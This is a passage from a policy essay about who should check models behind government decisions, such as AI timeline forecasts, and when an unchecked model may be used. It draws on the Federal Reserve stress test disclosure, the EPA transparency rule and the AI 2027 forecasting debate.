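The AQuA Book offers a partial solution. For a repeat run of the same analysis, it recommends that the checker concentrate on the program version and the new data and parameters. The agency could therefore review the equations thoroughly once and then check only the inputs that had changed. This would be enough when the forecasters add a new time horizon to an existing model. If they replaced the equations, as they did in December 2025, the agency would have to keep using the old version until it had reviewed the new one.

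The AQuA Book now explains how to check analysis that uses AI, and NASA's supporting handbook covers how to apply the standard to AI models (NASA, 2026). An agency would need this advice to assess a population simulated by language-model agents, but it has little bearing on a conventional program that forecasts AI progress.

Finally, AI companies might react to the forecast. The AQuA Book briefly mentions that people may change their behaviour when they learn about a model, and gives this as a possible reason not to publish the model. A licensing rule makes the problem much worse, because the companies subject to the rule also supply some of the evidence that triggers it. A company that wanted to avoid licensing could delay giving METR access to its best system, which would keep the measured time horizon low and push the forecast date back. The agency would find no error in the code, data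 or equations. It could legally require access for testing, or assume a longer horizon when a measurement is missing, and it should settle this before it chooses the threshold.

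## Who should check, and when an unchecked model may be used

An agency that follows these standards still has to find someone to check the model. The candidates differ in how independent they are, how much of the model they can see, who pays them, and what they gain by finding an error.

### Six ways to organize a check

| Who checks | Independence | Access | Who pays | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
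| Volunteer critics | High | Whatever is public | Nobody | Reputation, or dislike of the conclusion |
| Bounty hunters | High, but the modeller may judge their claims | Whatever is public | The modeller, for each error | Money, but only for errors |
| Journals | Fairly high | Whatever authors must submit | The journal, or unpaid referees | Weak, since checks delay publication |
| Commissioned reviewers | Depends on who chooses them | Can be complete | Whoever commissions them | A good name, and further commissions |
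| Government analysts | Low if their own department wants the policy | Can be compulsory | Taxpayers | Avoiding a public failure |
| Several teams running one scenario | High if their models have separate origins | Each team sees its own model | Each team's funder | Doing better than the others |

Volunteer checks cost little and can be very good, as titotal's check of the AI 2027 timelines model was. But volunteers choose their own targets, usually models that are famous or that they distrust. Having many people read a report also doesn't replace having someone run the code. The AI 2027 team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario's text, yet the faulty formula remained in the timelines model until after publication.

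The $500 bounties that titotal and Peter Johnson received would not cover a professional's time. Suppose a professional needs 40 hours to check a model, charges $50 an hour, and has a one-in-five chance of finding a qualifying error. The bounty would have to be $10,000 for the professional to break even on average. A $500 bounty therefore mostly rewards people who would have checked anyway. It also pays nothing to someone who checks carefully and finds the model sound, so good results tend to go unreported.

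Journals can refuse to publish a paper until its code works, but such a rule is effective only if they enforce it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a 2006 study of the *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking*, which required authors to share their data. Only 68 of 266 articles had the required entry in the archive, and the investigators could replicate just 14 of 62 empirical studies. Most AI forecasts appear on their authors' websites, so no editor can require working code before they are published.

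Commissioned reviewers can spend longer on a model and see confidential material. In the 1990s, opponents of stricter US air pollution limits demanded the data from Harvard's Six Cities study, which had linked fine particles to earlier deaths. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to organize a reanalysis. The Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers both fund the institute, which made it harder to dismiss its reviewers as hired supporters of either side. The reviewers received the data and reported in 2000 that they had reproduced the original results.

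Government analysts can demand access that nobody else would get. In 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors examined the data and modelling assumptions of the 19 most important banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine found private money within six months. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury at the time, says in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) that this review helped make the loss estimates credible. A government backstop also helped restore confidence.

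The last option is to give several teams the same assumptions and compare their results. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began doing this in December 2020. According to its own evaluation, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model while the assumptions held, which was 22 weeks on average before a new variant made them invalid. AI forecasters could do the same by running the AI Futures Model, GATE and Thomas Kwa's model with the same path for computation. Any remaining difference in the forecast dates would come from the equations and the other inputs. Agreement would be less informative because these models are not independent.

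### Reasons for keeping a model secret

Most of these checks depend on access, and modellers sometimes have good reasons to refuse it. Confidential data is the easiest of these to work around, because usually only the records are confidential, not the equations. A modeller can publish the code with an invented dataset in the same format, so outsiders can at least run the program and look for mistakes.

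Commercial value is a weaker reason for keeping a model secret when the customer is a government. A company that sells simulated populations may not want competitors to see how its agents work, but a ministry can require in the contract that its own reviewers be allowed to inspect the model.

Misuse is a harder problem, because an accurate model is more dangerous than a poor one. Luo and colleagues point out that a crowd simulation that helps planners evacuate an event could also show an attacker how to cause the most harm. A simulation of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government improve their access to healthcare or find the most effective way to deport them. Keeping a model secret gives some protection against an attacker, but none when the government that holds the model misuses it, and it may prevent anyone else from noticing the misuse.

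The people a model governs may also game it by changing the things it measures but not the things it is meant to control. The Federal Reserve has argued about this for years.

### The Federal Reserve opens its models

Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how large banks would fare in an invented recession. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it uses 21 component models to project each bank's capital over nine quarters. Since 2020 the result has helped to set how much capital the bank must hold:

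stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year's planned dividends.

All of these are percentages of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. Suppose a bank's ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the test, and its dividends come to 0.5%. Its buffer is then 3.5%, or $35 billion if it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. If it can make the projected fall half a percentage point smaller, it needs $5 billion less capital, even if none of its loans has become safer.

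The Federal Reserve used to publish the general structure of its models and their most important variables, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result. In December 2024, bank trade groups sued for more disclosure. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the models' equations, coefficients and known limitations, along with its reasons for choosing each model, and invited comments. It also proposed to seek comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. It expected outside criticism to improve the models, and banks to plan better if they understood their requirements. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that disclosure had taken a lawsuit. She complained of "limited transparency", large swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

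Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, compares full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Renewing them in a real downturn would have been prohibitively expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

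This example is good evidence that banks will game a test, but weaker evidence for keeping its details secret, because the banks did it while most of those details were still confidential. They only needed to know that the scenario would be a severe recession. Full disclosure could still help them find subtler weaknesses, such as a type of loan whose risk the models underestimate. Barr also criticizes the Federal Reserve for acknowledging that gaming would increase without trying to estimate its effect on capital.

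*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) predicts that banks will object to errors that raise their requirements and keep quiet about errors that lower them. Suppose a set of models contains ten errors. Five overstate a bank's losses by 0.1 points each and five understate them by the same amount, so the total is right. If the bank gets only the first five corrected, each correction is justified, but the models then understate its losses by half a point. To prevent this, the Federal Reserve would need commenters with a reason to look for the five that understate losses.

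Barr also objected to the new models themselves. He calculated that three groups of them would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, a difference of roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model relies partly on the banks' own estimates. Because the models are now public, outsiders can examine this disagreement themselves.

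Barr had also predicted that public comment would make the models slow to change. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the 2026 test would generally use the 2025 models while officials reviewed the comments. When the Federal Reserve also decided to leave banks' buffers unchanged, Barr dissented again, writing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that the stagnation he had warned of was already happening. The delay was a real drawback, but one year's delay during a change of system doesn't show that it will recur.

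The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that the final rules closely follow the proposals (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The bank groups welcomed them. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the campaign group Better Markets, thought the test had become too hollow to set capital requirements and that supervisors should instead use it to look for weaknesses. The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

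From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results, and it expects its changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile. Simple arithmetic could account for this. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ are three successive results, the two-year average changes by

(X₂ + X₃)/2 − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = (X₃ − X₁)/2.

If the results vary independently from year to year, this change is typically half the size of the change in a single year's result. The requirement would become steadier even if the models were no more accurate, and it would respond more slowly to a new risk.

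It is too early to know whether disclosure will increase gaming. One sign would be banks moving into assets that appear safer in the Federal Reserve's models than in the banks' own. Supervisors can look for this because the largest banks must run the same scenarios through their own models. But Barr warns of a "model monoculture" in which banks neglect their own methods and concentrate on the official ones. The two sets of results would then agree, and supervisors would lose one of their best ways to detect gaming.

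### Access under supervision

A modeller who can't publish everything can let selected reviewers inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement, as Harvard did with its pollution data. The reviewers then publish their findings but not the model. Such a review is worth little if the modeller chooses the reviewers or can veto their report. The reviewers also need to choose their own runs and inputs, because a modeller can easily prepare a demonstration that works. Their report should list whatever they weren't allowed to see.

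A few reviewers can match a much larger public audience. If each of n people has an independent chance q of finding a particular error, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Three specialists who each have a 40% chance of finding the error would together find it 78% of the time, about as often as thirty casual readers who each have a 5% chance (79%). In practice both figures may be too high, because the specialists may have the same training and overlook the same things, and the thirty readers may never turn up.

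The Federal Reserve could have given academics with no ties to banks supervised access to its models and decided later whether to publish them. Barr's strongest procedural point is that it revealed the models before asking whether disclosure was a good idea, and it cannot make published equations secret again. But with supervised access, everyone else has to trust the reviewers. The banks would probably not have accepted that arrangement, because they wanted to predict their own requirements and to know that somebody had checked the models.

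### Two proposals for AI policy

Luo and colleagues want governments to meet three conditions before using simulated populations in important decisions. Governments should not treat a simulation of a marginalized group as a neutral technical finding, simulate people without their participation, or use a simulation unless someone is accountable for it.

Under the last condition, the official record would name who commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and validated the results, and would describe what the model can't capture. Luo and colleagues give a legal reason for this. Americans who challenge a policy as discriminatory need to trace it to an identifiable decision-maker, which is very difficult if the important choices are hidden in a program. The party that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by the policy should have a formal way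 to contest it. Developers would also publish a report on each simulation and update it after every new use, including uses that failed.

These requirements would suit AI forecasts too. In the licensing example, the record would show who chose the 30% threshold and whose inputs the agency used. Meeting the requirements would also take fairly little work, since most involve writing down what somebody already knows.

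Luo and colleagues want affected communities to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, because people may notice false assumptions about their own lives that a technical reviewer would miss. That is plausible, but they also want to count any divergence between the simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. A divergence is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the model or the community is wrong, because members may disagree with one another and people often predict their own behaviour badly. Independent validation has a similar limit, because reviewers also need a trustworthy record to compare the simulation with, and Luo and colleagues argue that no such record exists for many marginalized groups.

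Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, writing about AI research in general, want policymakers to demand preregistration (publishing hypotheses and methods before an experiment), larger samples, and the publication of negative results. They suggest that governments could provide computing power for the larger samples. They argue that if officials can't tell reliable findings from unreliable ones, AI companies can exploit the confusion to shape regulation in their favour.

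Their evidence shows that other sciences have had serious problems. For example, a cancer biology project set out to repeat 193 experiments but managed only 50, and the effects it found were on average 85% smaller than the original ones. They offer less evidence about AI. The number of computer science papers grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, faster than in the other fields they compared, but that doesn't show what share of them is wrong. They also don't test whether their three practices lead to better regulation.

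Preregistration would still be useful for forecasting models. If Kokotajlo published his inputs before running a model, readers wouldn't have to take his word that he chose them without looking at the results.

### When a demand for openness blocks evidence

A government can also use reproducibility as a reason to ignore research. In 2018 the EPA proposed to base major regulations only on studies whose data and models were open enough for outsiders to validate. Supporters said the public should be able to check the science behind expensive rules. Critics, including many scientific organizations, replied that the proposal would exclude some of the best evidence on pollution, because studies of people's health often rely on confidential medical records. Their main example was the Six Cities study. Independent reviewers had reproduced its results, but its data were not public.

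The final rule, published in January 2021, was milder. It told the agency to give more weight to studies with available data and let the agency's head grant exemptions. A federal judge in Montana ruled that the agency was wrong to treat the rule as merely internal procedure. The agency, by then under a new administration, asked the court to vacate the rule. The court did so less than a month after the rule was published, without deciding whether the policy was a good one.

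In May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order requires federal agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent and open about uncertainty, and to publish the data and models behind influential findings, including source code. The White House presented it as a response to failed replications and declining trust in science. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against it. Many of them did not dispute the principles, and objected mainly that the order puts a political appointee in charge of investigating violations and correcting the science.

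As written, the order is more careful about secrecy than the EPA's first proposal. It allows for personal privacy and confidential business information, and it exempts models that agencies use to choose enforcement targets, presumably because the targets would game them. But its effect depends on how officials apply it. An appointee who demands source code only for studies that support regulation could block inconvenient evidence while following the text.

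Agencies can reduce this danger by accepting a supervised review in place of public data and by applying the same test to evidence on both sides. They should also give an irreproducible study less weight instead of ignoring it. If officials exclude every AI forecast that fails a strict test, they will still assume some rate of AI improvement, and nobody will have checked that assumption.

### A flawed model or none

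Kokotajlo and Lifland take a similar position in their reply to titotal, where they argue that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. If that person ignores speculation about artificial general intelligence, they are in effect assuming that it is far away. The alternative to a model is intuition, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think that using both is better than using intuition alone.

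Titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical support or a good record of matching data before anyone bases decisions on it. Titotal accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise but warns that a casual reader may see the charts and code and assume that the forecast is rigorous.

A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose unaided judgement about a date is typically wrong by J years and a model by M years, with neither biased towards early or late dates. If a forecaster gives the model a weight of w and the correlation between the two errors is r, the typical error of the combined forecast is

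√( (1 − w)²J² + w²M² + 2w(1 − w)rJM ).

The table uses J = 4 and M = 8, so the model is much worse than the forecaster.

| Weight on the model | Typical error if the two errors are unrelated | Typical error if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20% | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 40% | 4.0 years | 4.9 years |
| 100% | 8.0 years | 8.0 years |

If the errors are unrelated, even this bad model improves the forecast when it gets less than 40% of the weight. Kokotajlo and Lifland are then right, provided that readers are sceptical enough to stay below that limit. If impressive charts persuade readers to give the model more weight, they would do better without it, as titotal fears. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the model doesn't help at any weight. Correlated errors are likely when forecasters fill a model with their own guesses, because much of its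 output is then their own judgement in another form.

Other people can find the mistakes in a model, as titotal did in the AI 2027 program, and the calculation leaves out this advantage. An intuition that nobody has written down is much harder to correct. The advantage exists only if someone checks the model, so it is a better reason to publish a flawed model than to act on one.

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. The forecasters accept that many different curves fit the data and say they never wanted people to trust their model completely. Both sides recommend plans that would still work under extreme uncertainty and warn against actions that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong.

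They interpret that advice differently. Lifland says "extreme uncertainty" could mean an equal chance of artificial general intelligence in each of the next 1,000 years, or 1% per decade, a chance that most people could safely ignore. It could also mean giving some weight to the short timelines of many researchers at AI companies, which would justify preparing now. So people who follow the advice to be robust still need a rough probability.

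Sometimes no robust plan exists. Another participant in the debate, who works on AI governance, argued that someone who expects advanced AI within a few years should perhaps go into state policy immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years should spend longer building expertise. A compromise might be poor in both cases. The same writer defended people who had saved less or put off having children because they expected advanced AI soon, and called these choices fair hedges. That seems too relaxed about children, since a couple who wait several years may be unable to have any.

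Researchers could test whether charts and code give a forecast false authority. They could show some readers a forecast with its charts and code, show others the same numbers described as a guess, and compare how much each group changes its plans. Neither side cites such an experiment.

### Acting before the check is finished

Officials may have to decide while a review is still under way. Waiting is worthwhile if the expected benefit of the review, calculated as for any other check, outweighs the harm from the delay.

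Suppose a review takes three months, each month of delay costs £2 million, and the review has a 10% chance of changing the decision. If officials can easily reverse the policy, a mistake might cost £20 million before they do so. Waiting for the review is then worth £2 million (10% of £20 million) but costs £6 million, so they should act now and continue the review. If the policy is permanent and a mistake would cost £200 million, waiting is worth £20 million, so they should wait.

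Officials can therefore reasonably use an unchecked model as a reason to collect more data, commission a second model, or take precautions that they can later withdraw. It shouldn't be the main reason for a permanent law. Emergencies are the hardest case, because the harm from waiting and the harm from a mistake can both be very large. When Britain went into lockdown in March 2020, outsiders could not yet run Imperial's code. A government in that position could use a model provisionally, set a date by which an independent team must have rerun it, and state which findings would make ministers reconsider. It should publish the date and these criteria at the start, because ministers who have defended a policy for several weeks have a strong reason to put off the review.
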